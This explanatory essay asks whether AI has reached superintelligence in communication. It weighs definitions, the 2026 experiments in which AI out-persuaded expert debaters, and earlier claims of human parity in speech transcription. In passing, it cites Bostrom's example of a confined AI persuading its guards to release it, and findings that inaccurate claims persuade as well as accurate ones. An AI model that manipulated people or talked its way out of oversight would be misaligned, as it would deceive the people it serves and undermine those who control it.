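# Has artificial superintelligence already been reached in some forms of communication, and what would count as evidence?

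## What is claimed when AI is called superintelligent at communicating?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI whose intelligence greatly exceeds that of the best humans in virtually all domains of interest. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* defines it almost the same way, as a system that exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains. People long used the word mainly in forecasts, but in 2025 and 2026 several writers began using it to describe the present. Part of the case for doing so rests on what AI systems do with language. They hold conversations, translate and give advice, and in a set of experiments published in 2026 they changed people's minds more than champion debaters did. Whether this amounts to superintelligence depends a good deal on how the speaker defines the word.

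The systems in question are large language models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train a model on an enormous quantity of text. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. To write, the model picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings and problems with checkable solutions, until it answers questions and follows instructions instead of just continuing a text. A chat system such as ChatGPT or Claude is an interface around such a model. At each turn, the model receives the conversation so far and instructions from the company, which are usually hidden from the user.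 Often it can also search the web or run code.

A chess engine is much narrower. It examines a huge number of continuations from a position, scores where they lead and chooses a move. The strongest engines have been far better than every human player for years, but they can't write. Willison (2026) quotes the writer Robin Sloan, who contrasts language models with AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. Sloan argues that developers trained every landmark system of AlphaGo's kind for a particular purpose, while language models, which also had a purpose, turned out to be general. Sloan concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is here. But generality is only breadth, so a system could do a thousand things at the level of a decent amateur and still be general. A superintelligence would have to do nearly all of them better than the best people alive.

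The breadth of language systems also makes it easy to read too much into their success. People generally didn't conclude from a chess engine's wins that it could run a company. But a chat system that changes a stranger's mind about immigration policy can also translate a contract and write software, so people are tempted to draw conclusions about everything else it does from one impressive result.

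### Three claims under one word

People who call AI superintelligent at communicating may be making any of these claims:

- General superintelligence exists now, and its way with words is one sign of it.
- AI exceeds every human in one communicative domain, that is, in one kind of task that people do mainly by exchanging language, such as persuading or translating. This is narrow superhuman performance, and it carries no claim about any other domain.
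- AI beat a particular group of humans, the comparison group, in a particular test.

Each claim on this list supports the ones below it, but not the ones above it. A general superintelligence would outdo every human at nearly all communicative tasks, and a system that outdoes every human at persuading would, given a fair test, beat whichever persuaders an experimenter recruited. But beating some debaters doesn't show that a system would beat trial lawyers, and beating every living persuader wouldn't show that it could plan a bridge. Losses are more informative than wins here, because a single group of people who reliably out-persuade a system would disprove the claim that it exceeds every human persuader.

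*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) includes a scale, drawn up for the research organisation Forethought, that helps show how far apart the two lower claims are. Its levels are the median human, the median professional at the task, the peak human, and "genuinely superhuman persuasion". Linch's examples of peak humans include Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political discussion, and Henry Kissinger and Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. Experimenters can hire professionals, but someone like Clinton is harder to recruit and might not be at his best typing to a stranger in a survey window.

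A headline can travel from the narrowest claim to the widest without anyone telling a lie. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran the experiments with the debaters, and they conclude that AI was the more capable persuader in text conversation than "the expert humans we tested". Two sentences later they write that the question is "no longer whether AI can out-persuade humans", and by then the experts, the text and the test have all dropped out. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put the heading "AI can decisively out-persuade humans" over his summary of the work in *Import AI 462*, an issue of his newsletter, though his summary does restore the limit to text. In the headline of Atlantico's *IA vs humains* (2026), the tested debaters became the best debaters in the world. (All 56 had reached at least the semifinals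 of a major international competition; four were world champions.)

In November, *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) used the heading "On paper, frontier AIs are superhuman at persuasion". "On paper" is an important qualification because Tadepalli goes on to argue that the effect fails to show up in real politics, but readers who skim will miss it. A further change of wording can turn the claim into one about general superintelligence. Tadepalli reproduces an October 2026 post in which Elon Musk expected many people to succumb to "super persuasive super intelligences". Musk mentions no study and may have had something else in mind, but his wording calls the persuasive systems superintelligences without showing that they are. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had kept the two ideas separate in a 2023 post that Tadepalli places beside Musk's. Altman expected superhuman persuasion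 to come well before superhuman general intelligence.

### Who claims what

Noah Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, makes the widest claim. In an essay of early 2026, which Asia Times republished, he argues that today's AI is already superintelligent because it can do things no human can. A hundred years ago, he thinks, people would have counted rapid calculation and a large memory as intelligence. Once computers had both, people kept the word for what computers still couldn't do, such as logical reasoning, matching patterns and talking. Language models can now do much of that about as well as people can, and they also have a computer's speed and memory. With this combination, they can read an entire scientific literature in a few minutes and extract many of its basic conclusions. They can be expert in all complex subjects at once, they write far faster than anyone,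 and they don't sleep.

Smith credits the models with "roughly human-level language ability" and finds their superhuman abilities elsewhere. He remarks that AI has become much better at mathematics and coding while the basic chatbot doesn't seem much more intelligent to talk to, and he wonders whether people are already near the limit of what is possible in conversation. His picture of AI is the android Data from *Star Trek*, who is far ahead of people at scientific modelling and about level with them in conversation. In a later essay on Noahpinion, he writes that AGI or ASI "is certainly here" and that linguistic communication now seems like a solved problem, but by "solved" he means that the models reliably sound like a human being. This is a claim of parity and doesn't support the view that AI talks better than people do.

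He also grants that AI is "jagged", meaning much better than people at some tasks and worse at others, but he replies that humans are jagged too. Chimps have better working memory than people, his rabbit tells sounds apart better than he does, and nobody concludes that humans lack intelligence. This is a good reply to someone who denies that AI is intelligent at all, but a weaker defence of the "super". One commenter on Noahpinion objected that an intelligence well below human level at many common-sense tasks is not what people usually mean by "superintelligence". Another asked why a scientist who had praised the tool was still working at all if a superintelligence could do his job. On the usual definition the objectors are right, because only equalling people in conversation, taste and judgement is a large exception to "virtually all domains". Smith cares more about power than about definitions.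 Humans took over the planet with worse short-term memories than chimps, and he thinks that AI with lasting autonomy, good robots and an automated supply chain could take over from us without being better at everything.

The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes in the later essay, also thinks that superintelligence has arrived, and he does use conversation as evidence. He proposes talking for an hour to Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, then to your ten smartest friends, and asking which is smarter. The test is weak because it measures an impression, ten friends are not the best humans at anything in particular, and a model that has read nearly everything will seem brilliant for an hour however good or bad its judgement is.

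Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, agrees that superintelligence is already here, but he applies the word to collectives rather than chatbots. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports that his examples at a Harvard talk in November 2025 were corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, all of which have capabilities that individuals lack. The abstract for the talk, Berkman Klein Center's *How to be the Superintelligence You’ve Been Waiting For* (2025), adds markets to the list. Weyl thinks such collectives are held together by common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. In the fairy tale, everyone can see that the emperor is naked, but they don't know that everyone else sees it until the child laughs. Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is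 Already Here—and It’s Social* (2025) describes one of his favourite tools, a Taiwanese platform that groups users by viewpoint and promotes posts on which opposed groups agree.

As Weyl uses the term, superintelligences have existed for thousands of years, and a chat system could at most become part of one. His view is therefore no evidence either way on whether a language model can out-argue a debater. But it does highlight that the value of a message to a group depends partly on who else has heard it, which one-to-one tests don't capture. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, mentions the idea that bureaucracies and markets are a kind of "artificial" intelligence. However, the definition of ASI that Clark quotes from the paper requires outperforming large collectives of human experts, so an AI would have to outperform roughly the kinds of groups that Weyl already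 calls superintelligent.

The United States government now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, which can mislead readers of official documents. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. The definition clause, which appears in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, gives the new term the scope that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, covering machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. A chess engine or a spam filter plausibly qualifies, and an agency can say it uses "super intelligence" to translate its letters without claiming that the translations are good. Trump also asked his science adviser to propose a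 statutory definition, so the legal meaning may change.

Hackenburg and colleagues have the most data and make the narrowest claim. They found that AI was more persuasive in text conversation than the people they recruited. They say that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, as might someone the audience already knows and trusts, such as a friend or a family doctor. They leave open what would happen in speech or face to face. Their wording has also become more careful. Clark quotes an earlier version, titled *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, which compared AI with the most expert humans "we could recruit". The title now includes the words "in text-based dialogue", and the comparison is with the experts "we tested". The finding does not concern general intelligence, but their explanation fits Smith's recipe rather well, since they attribute the advantage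 to the speed and volume at which a model produces text.

### What success means in each domain

"Communicating" covers several kinds of task, and a system could excel at one and be mediocre at another. Success also means something different in each.

- In persuasion, success is a changed mind. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as changing people's attitudes, beliefs or actions through conversation, by giving them reasons that they can inspect and reject; manipulation gets round that process by deceiving them. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with a policy, from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation, and compared the shift with that of people who had chatted about something neutral. Linch's sense of persuasion is much wider and takes in deception, relationship-building and mass campaigns, so a win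 in a short text chat covers only a corner of it.
- In translation, success is faithful meaning. A reader of the translation should get what a reader of the original gets, including the tone, the jokes and, in a contract, the obligations. There is a source text to check against, which most other communicative tasks lack.
- In advice, success is a good decision. The person should choose better, by the light of their own aims, than they would have done otherwise. Whether they liked the adviser is a separate matter, and the outcome may take years to appear.
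- In comfort, success is felt support. The person feels understood and less alone. Their own report comes close to being the success itself here, though a tester may still want to know how they are doing a month later.
- In negotiation, success is a good agreement, one that leaves the negotiator's side better off than walking away would and that the other side will actually keep. A tester has to decide whether to score one side's gains or the joint result.

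Debate and long conversation can each involve more than one of these. A debater has to persuade an audience while an opponent tries to persuade it of the opposite. Someone giving advice or comfort over weeks of conversation has to remember what the other person said and stay consistent with it.

The same conversation can succeed by one of these measures and fail by another. Someone who talks a pensioner into a bad investment is persuasive but gives bad advice. Someone who agrees with every complaint a grieving friend makes may comfort the friend that evening but lead them to a worse decision the next morning. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changed minds, so a high score for persuasion is not evidence that the listener ended up better informed.

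## Can a system be superintelligent in one domain only?

Under nearly every published definition, a system can't be superintelligent in one domain only, because superintelligence means surpassing humans at almost everything. Most sources use other terms for a machine that surpasses humans at one thing. However, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did most to popularize the word "superintelligence", also allowed a restricted use of it. And communication may not be a single domain in the way that chess is, because people can talk about anything.

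### What the definitions require

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good, defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that would far outdo even the cleverest person at "all the intellectual activities" of which people are capable. This definition excludes a machine that excels in only one domain. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. But this argument depends only on the ability to design machines, so a machine that was brilliant at that and poor at everything else might start the same process. A machine that was brilliant only at persuasion would need to persuade engineers to do the design work.

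In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition of superintelligence as an intellect far ahead of the ablest people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. A machine that could prove any theorem but couldn't tell that a customer was angry would fall short, as would one with perfect social skills and no scientific creativity. Bostrom also uses conversation to exclude companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. By this standard, the corporations and democracies that Weyl calls superintelligent don't qualify.

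The definition of superintelligence that most people now use comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and it requires a system to greatly exceed human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom says the chess program Deep Fritz doesn't qualify because it is smart only at chess. But he adds that superintelligence within one domain could still matter, and he proposes to name the domain whenever he means this narrower sense. An "engineering superintelligence", for example, would vastly outperform the best human minds at engineering. His usage therefore supports calling a system superintelligent in one domain, provided that the domain is always named.

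The book also distinguishes three forms that a superintelligence might take:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, far outstrips that of any existing cognitive system.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals.

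All three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence are general. His speed form is a mind that does everything faster. Hackenburg and colleagues trace AI's advantage in persuasion to the speed and volume of its text, but writing is only one activity. Similarly, a campaign that ran a million copies of a chatbot, each talking to one voter, would have a collective superintelligence only if the copies together also did far better than existing groups at science, planning and much else.

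Bostrom comes closest to the topic of communication in his list of six "cognitive superpowers": improving one's own intelligence, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system has a superpower if it excels sufficiently at the corresponding task, and a full superintelligence would have all six. Social manipulation includes rhetoric and persuasion. In Bostrom's examples, a confined AI persuades its guards to release it, or an AI recruits human supporters and sways governments. He isn't sure whether a system could have one superpower for long without acquiring the rest. Building a machine with any of them seems to him "AI-complete", meaning that nobody can do it without, in effect, building general AI. The persuasion experiments don't refute this, because moving a stranger several points on an agreement scale falls far short of persuading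 a guard to release an AI.

The distinction between general and narrow superintelligence can have legal consequences. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence, which hundreds of public figures signed. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A ban with this definition wouldn't cover a system that was more persuasive than every living person but did nothing else unusually well, so restricting such a system would require a separate rule.

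Some definitions are more demanding. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) defines superintelligence as a system that far surpasses human capabilities across all domains and outperforms collective human expertise. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) puts any system that performs a single narrow function "at human level or better" in the lowest category, artificial narrow intelligence. This category has no upper limit on performance, so a program could be a thousand times better than anyone at its one function and still be narrow AI.

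### The levels grid

The Google DeepMind paper *Position*, usually known as "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), turns the definitions into a grid. The rows measure performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people, and the columns measure generality, or how many tasks it does that well. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The table gives a selection of the paper's examples, which date from 2023.

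| Level | Standard | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Humans doing small tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri; language models on short essays | Not yet achieved |
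| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly; the image generator DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5. Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | Artificial superintelligence; not yet achieved |

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. To count as competent at writing English, a system must match the median adult who is literate and fluent in English. In the general column, a system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks. ChatGPT was therefore at level 1 in 2023, since it was already competent at short essays but still weak at mathematics and factual accuracy. These placements are old, but the reasoning still applies to current models, which *From AGI to ASI* describes as superhuman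 in many respects but still not general enough for AGI.

Morris and colleagues use the name "superintelligence" only for the bottom right cell of their grid, which is for systems that are both general and superhuman. By their definitions, a system can't be superintelligent in one domain only. They call AlphaFold "Superhuman Narrow AI" because it predicts a protein's shape from its sequence better than the world's top scientists but does nothing else.

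The upper levels are less exact than they look. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, and AlphaGo, which beat a top Go professional, are both at level 4. Level 5 in chess goes to Stockfish, a later and much stronger engine. If beating a champion isn't enough for the top level in chess, beating four champion debaters probably shouldn't be enough in persuasion. However, *From AGI to ASI* calls AlphaGo superhuman, so researchers at the same company put the boundary in different places. Morris and colleagues also rate DALL-E 2 as expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw, but by their own rule they should compare it with people who can draw. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of competing AGI definitions, finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further.

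For the general column, Morris and colleagues don't say which tasks count or how many a system must pass. They expect the required percentage of tasks to be very high, though probably not 100%, since individual humans are generally intelligent without being good at everything. A follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), proposes a taxonomy of human cognition that testers could use to build a list of tasks.

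### A chess engine, a translator and a persuasive chatbot

The chess engine Stockfish is a clear case of superhuman narrow AI because it performs one task with fixed rules and no human can beat it.

How a translation system ranks depends on how the task is defined. Suppose a system translates between a hundred languages. If the task is to translate contracts from German into English, it is compared with skilled German-English translators and might be competent, expert or better. If the task is to translate between any two of the hundred languages, it outperforms 100% of humans, because nobody alive speaks them all. Morris and colleagues accept this kind of superiority. They mention that a superintelligence might communicate with animals, a skill at which any success would beat every human. But a system can outperform everyone in this way with mediocre translations, and a client with one German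 contract would still be better off with a good human translator.

A persuasive chatbot belongs in more than one place on the grid. If the task is to change a stranger's stated opinion in a short text conversation, the results with the debaters are evidence for a high row in the narrow column, perhaps the 99th percentile. Raising that to 100% would require an argument about all the persuaders who weren't tested. The chatbot is also a general language model, and its level in the general column depends on most of the other things it can do. Morris and colleagues note that a general system may reach higher levels on a subset of tasks, and they suggest that developers publish this mixture of levels. A fair entry might read "general AI at a modest level, with exceptional performance at short persuasive chats".

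*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (Zhang, Qi and Zhou, 2024) adds a "broad" column between narrow and general for this kind of system. A "specialized generalist" surpasses 90% of human experts in at least one task and is at least as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of others. The persuasive chatbot fits this description well, and the term does not imply superintelligence.

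In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) go further and object to the two columns themselves. They argue that generality comes in degrees, and that anyone forecasting a system's impact needs to know how general it is. On their six-step scale, a system at G.0 can't perform a task in any domain, and one at G.1 masters a single task, such as one game. G.2 covers a closely related set of tasks, such as board games. At G.3 a system works across domains that call on different abilities, at G.4 across most human cognitive domains, and at G.5 across all of them. They put AlphaGo at G.1 and ChatGPT-3.5, a 2022 chatbot, at G.3.

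Their objection seems right, and it matters more for communication than for chess. A system that excels at persuading strangers about policy is near G.1. One that excels at persuading anybody about anything is more general, and one that also translates, advises and comforts better than people is still more general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3 partly because it can give advice and translate, which they regard as tasks from different domains. On a binary grid, all these systems would count as narrow until, at some unstated point, one of them became general. The scale measures only breadth, though, so a G.3 rating doesn't show that ChatGPT-3.5 outperforms anyone at any task.

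"Outperforms 100% of humans" also assumes that performances can be ranked. In *Political economy of superhuman AI*, Ismail (2022) points out that "superhuman" has a clear enough meaning in chess but often not in games where one side's gain isn't the other side's loss. His example is the centipede game, in which two players take turns either stopping the game or letting it continue, which enlarges the total payoff. Whoever has the last turn gains by stopping. The other player can foresee this and does better to stop one turn earlier, and the same reasoning applies at every earlier turn, so in theory the first player should stop at once. In experiments with long games of this type, people overwhelmingly continue at first, and they earn more than the theory's perfect players would. A flawless reasoner could therefore do worse than an average person, because success depends on what the partner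 does. Success in much of communication also depends on the other person. An experimenter can score and rank persuasion, but it is less clear what it would mean to comfort people better than 100% of humans, since some people want comfort only from a particular person, such as their sister.

### Superintelligence as a score

*From AGI to ASI* excludes systems that are superhuman in single domains from its definition of superintelligence. It requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and to finish perhaps ten times sooner. For persuasion, the comparison would be with an organisation the size of a large company that had a decade to work out how to persuade one voter, and no experiment has come close to testing that.

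To ground the idea that intelligence is a continuum, the paper uses the Legg-Hutter score, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of its fourteen authors, proposed in 2007. In words, the score is an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with more weight on simple tasks. In symbols:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, a world that responds to the agent's actions and gives rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The sum runs over every computable environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another counts about a thousandth as much.

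A specialist scores very badly by this measure. If the shortest program that simulates chess against a given opponent is 1,000 bits long, perfect play against that opponent adds at most 2^(−1000) to the score, a decimal with about 300 zeros before its first nonzero digit. A program that simulated a human listener, with memories and opinions, would surely be longer, so persuading people adds almost nothing to the score directly.

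This is a strange result for anyone who cares about conversation, and *From AGI to ASI* doesn't use the score literally. Nobody could compute it for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. The paper mentions that the tasks could be restricted to those of current and future human interest. Communication would then count for a good deal, but how much would depend on who drew up the list, and excellence in one domain would still contribute only that domain's share of the average. A system could also have a high average and be hopeless at comforting people, which is the kind of gap that "virtually all domains" is supposed to rule out.

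### What "medical superintelligence" adds

Companies use the word "superintelligence" more freely. In June 2025 Microsoft published *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, about a system that coordinates language models to diagnose difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The system can ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis. In its best configuration it diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20%. The doctors worked without colleagues, reference books or AI tools, so the result doesn't show how the system compares with doctors who have that help. The title also doesn't claim that medical superintelligence has been reached.

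"Medical superintelligence" is a looser term than "narrow superhuman performance", but it can convey a wide margin over humans across a whole field, which is also how Bostrom meant "engineering superintelligence". Microsoft argues that a doctor has to choose between the breadth of a family doctor and a specialist's depth in one organ system, while an AI can have both. A medical superintelligence would then be far better than the best specialists across the whole of medicine. A program that read chest X-rays slightly better than every radiologist would be enough for narrow superhuman performance.

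Instead of calling a system superintelligent in one domain, a writer can state the margin and the field directly. "Superhuman by a wide margin across all of diagnosis" is easier to check. The word "superintelligence" is associated with sixty years of argument about machines that outdo people at everything, so readers are likely to assume the system excels in other domains too. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives a practical reason for naming capabilities, in an argument about AGI that also applies here. It argues that policy should depend on particular dangerous capabilities because AI develops unevenly. In 2024, for example, models could solve complex physics problems but couldn't reliably count the letter r in "strawberry". The paper selects cyberattacks, virology and automated AI research. Persuasion isn't among the three, but someone who wanted to add it would have to say who persuades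 whom, about what and by what means, and the term "persuasion superintelligence" would then add nothing.

### Is communication a narrow domain?

There is a serious argument that communication is not a single domain like chess or protein folding. Turing made a version of it in 1950, when he remarked that questions and answers could be used to introduce almost any field of human endeavour. A person can converse about tax law, grief, bridge design or the plot of a novel, but has to know something about each to do it well.

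To communicate better than every human in general, a system must beat the best person for each subject and audience. The best person to explain a new result in number theory to number theorists is a number theorist, probably the one who proved it. The best person to convince a team of engineers that their bridge is unsafe is an excellent engineer who also speaks well. The system has to outdo both of them, as well as the best oncologist advising a patient and the best diplomat at a border dispute. It would also need a good grasp of what other people know and want, which Morris and colleagues include among the abilities that a test for general intelligence should cover. If this argument is right, superhuman communication in general requires something close to superhuman ability in every field that people discuss. Those fields make up most of "virtually all domains", and the conclusion fits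 Bostrom's suspicion that social manipulation is an AI-complete problem.

The argument's weak point is the step from speaking well about a subject to being good at it. A science writer can explain a discovery better than the scientist who made it, and a barrister can present an engineer's evidence without being able to design a bridge. A system that had read everything might explain all existing knowledge better than any human and still discover nothing. It would fail Good's definition because it couldn't design a better machine, and Bostrom's because it lacked scientific creativity. Defenders can answer that this system isn't yet the best at all communication, because the best partner for talking through an unsolved research problem is someone who comes up with a new idea. This is true, but it makes research advice a kind of communication, and under a definition that wide, almost any mental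 work counts once somebody asks for the result in words. The amount of intelligence that communication requires therefore depends partly on whether we credit the speaker for the ideas or only for conveying them.

Bounded communication tasks require fewer abilities. In a ten-minute persuasive chat, the experimenter fixes the topic, the listener is a stranger, and neither side has to deal with the consequences. The system needs arguments, true or plausible claims, and some sense of how the listener is reacting. It doesn't need to remember the listener next month or carry out a plan. Chess is a precedent. Engines eventually beat every human player without most of the abilities people use in intellectual work, although some AI pioneers in the 1950s had thought that a successful chess machine would reach the core of human intellectual effort.

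Language models provide some evidence that a system can be much better with words than at other tasks. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports results from a test framework covering ten cognitive domains, on which GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57% overall. Models of this type did very well at reading and writing but poorly at storing long-term memories. Newer models are more capable, and a model can read and write very well without outdoing every human, so the result doesn't show whether this unevenness would persist at the superhuman level. But it makes it more plausible that a system could be the best in the world at short conversations and ordinary at much else.

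The ten-minute chat becomes a less narrow task as the experimenter removes its limits. If the listener can choose the topic, the system needs wide knowledge. If the listener is an expert who can check its claims, the system needs sound judgement in that expert's field. If the conversation resumes every week for a year, the system needs memory and consistency. If the listener acts on its advice, the system has to be right about the world. With each limit removed, beating every human requires more general intelligence, and a win in the ten-minute version is weaker evidence that the system can do it.

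## What happened to earlier claims that machines had surpassed people at language?

Researchers announced that machines had caught up with people at language well before the persuasion experiments of 2026. Microsoft made this claim for speech transcription in 2016, news translation in 2018 and a set of reading tasks in 2021. In 2025, two cognitive scientists reported that a chatbot had passed the Turing test. Some of these announcements put the machine ahead, while others claimed human parity, meaning that tests found no detectable difference in quality between the system and a specified group of people. Other researchers have since examined the tests, and their findings help in judging newer claims.

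### Transcribing telephone calls

Speech recognition has a simple measure, the word error rate. A scorer compares a transcript with a careful reference transcript and counts the words that are wrong (S), missing (D) or added (I). The scorer then divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

If a caller says "I think it was Tuesday" and the machine writes "I think it is a Tuesday", the transcript has one wrong word and one added word. That makes two errors for five spoken words, an error rate of 40%. Because added words count as errors, the rate can go above 100%.

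Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, tested Microsoft's system on two sets of recorded calls: Switchboard, in which pairs of strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. They measured the human error rate themselves, because they had traced the long-quoted figure of 4% to a "personal communication" with no data behind it. To do so, they added the recordings to the weekly batch of a commercial firm that transcribed audio for Microsoft, without saying they were a test. One transcriber typed and another corrected. The machine made very slightly fewer errors than the transcribers.

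Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM (2017) thought the human error rate looked high. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, they hired three transcribers with good records and taught them the conventions of the reference transcripts. Each spent 12 to 14 hours on every hour of audio, and a senior colleague then checked the work.

| Who transcribed | Switchboard | CallHome |
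|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Professionals on an ordinary job (Microsoft's test) | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| Best of three careful transcribers (IBM's test) | 5.1% | 6.8% |

Saon and colleagues concluded that machines had not reached human parity, which they called "a distant dream" for CallHome. Even before anyone had checked the transcripts, the weakest of their three transcribers had an error rate of 8.7% on CallHome, lower than that of either company's machine. They also pointed out that the machines had already been trained on the voices of 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers.

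Two of the Microsoft researchers, Stolcke and Droppo (2017), replied in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* that IBM had picked its best transcriber by looking at the test results. IBM's transcribers had also apparently heard whole conversations, while Microsoft's had heard the same short segments as the machine. Using more transcribers, or letting them confer, could lower the human error rate further, and Stolcke and Droppo asked how much of this a comparison should allow. They also had a good answer about the familiar voices. Their system made more errors on the four unfamiliar speakers (7.5% against 5.9%), but so did the human transcribers (7.7% against 6.0%), who hadn't trained on any of the speakers. These four were probably just harder to understand, though four is a very small sample.

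Both human error rates seem sound. Microsoft's machine had matched working professionals on an ordinary day, but to support a claim about the best humans, it would have had to beat the careful transcribers. The machine's errors also differed from people's. On CallHome, it mistook a hesitation such as "uh" for an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh" 45 times, while Microsoft's transcribers did so five times. A speaker uses "uh" to keep the turn and "uh-huh" to let the other person carry on, so the two have opposite meanings, but the error rate counts each mix-up as only one wrong word.

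Machines have since improved, and on clearly read English they now beat ordinary listeners. *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) compared several recognition systems with 20 people on the same short recordings, which the people could pause and replay. On clean audio, the listeners got 95.1% of the words right and a version of OpenAI's Whisper got 98.1%. With background noise, the listeners dropped to 85.6% and Whisper only to 94.1%. But the listeners came from diverse backgrounds and, unlike IBM's transcribers, weren't selected for skill. The scoring also limited the effect of Whisper's worst failures. Whisper sometimes gets stuck and repeats itself, and in a larger set of recordings it once made more than twenty errors for every word spoken, but de Oliveira and colleagues score any such transcript as having no words right.

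People who transcribe carefully can still outperform machines. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) reports a machine error rate of 5.14% against human transcripts, twice the 2.57% difference between two humans who transcribed the same clips, though the paper calls the gap modest.

Error rates also vary widely between speakers. In *PAREDA* (2026), a set of recorded research discussions, Whisper got 18.2% of words wrong for Australian speakers and about 10% for Indian speakers, and added noise raised these rates to 22.5% and 14.6%. *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) cites earlier findings that systems from Google, Amazon and Microsoft make more errors with people who learned English as a second language. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) reviews similar findings for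 African American speakers and attributes them mainly to training data that come disproportionately from white speakers. These gaps mean that no single error rate describes how well a system recognizes English, but they don't prove that a human listener would do better, since people struggle with unfamiliar accents too.

The dictation systems in *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) have error rates of 0.8% to 2.5% on normal speech, but four of them leave out 26% to 32% of whispered words. The main cause in one of the four was a separate program that detects whether anyone is speaking. When the testers relaxed that program's settings, the system left out only 5.7% of whispered words.

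Machines still struggle to transcribe conversations in which people talk over each other. Tawara, Cornell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Spoke What When?*, tested several systems on office meetings with three to seven speakers. The best system, which used several microphones and separated the voices before transcribing them, got 17.9% of words wrong where speech overlapped and 6.4% where one person spoke alone. Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general model from Google, had an error rate of 39.1% even when the scoring ignored its timing errors. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual-MsASR*, found that models attributed speech to the wrong person 9.1% of the time with two speakers and 25.6% with more than seven. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) reports that when two people speak at once, the machine often transcribes only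 the louder one, while human annotators typically get both right.

### Reading tests

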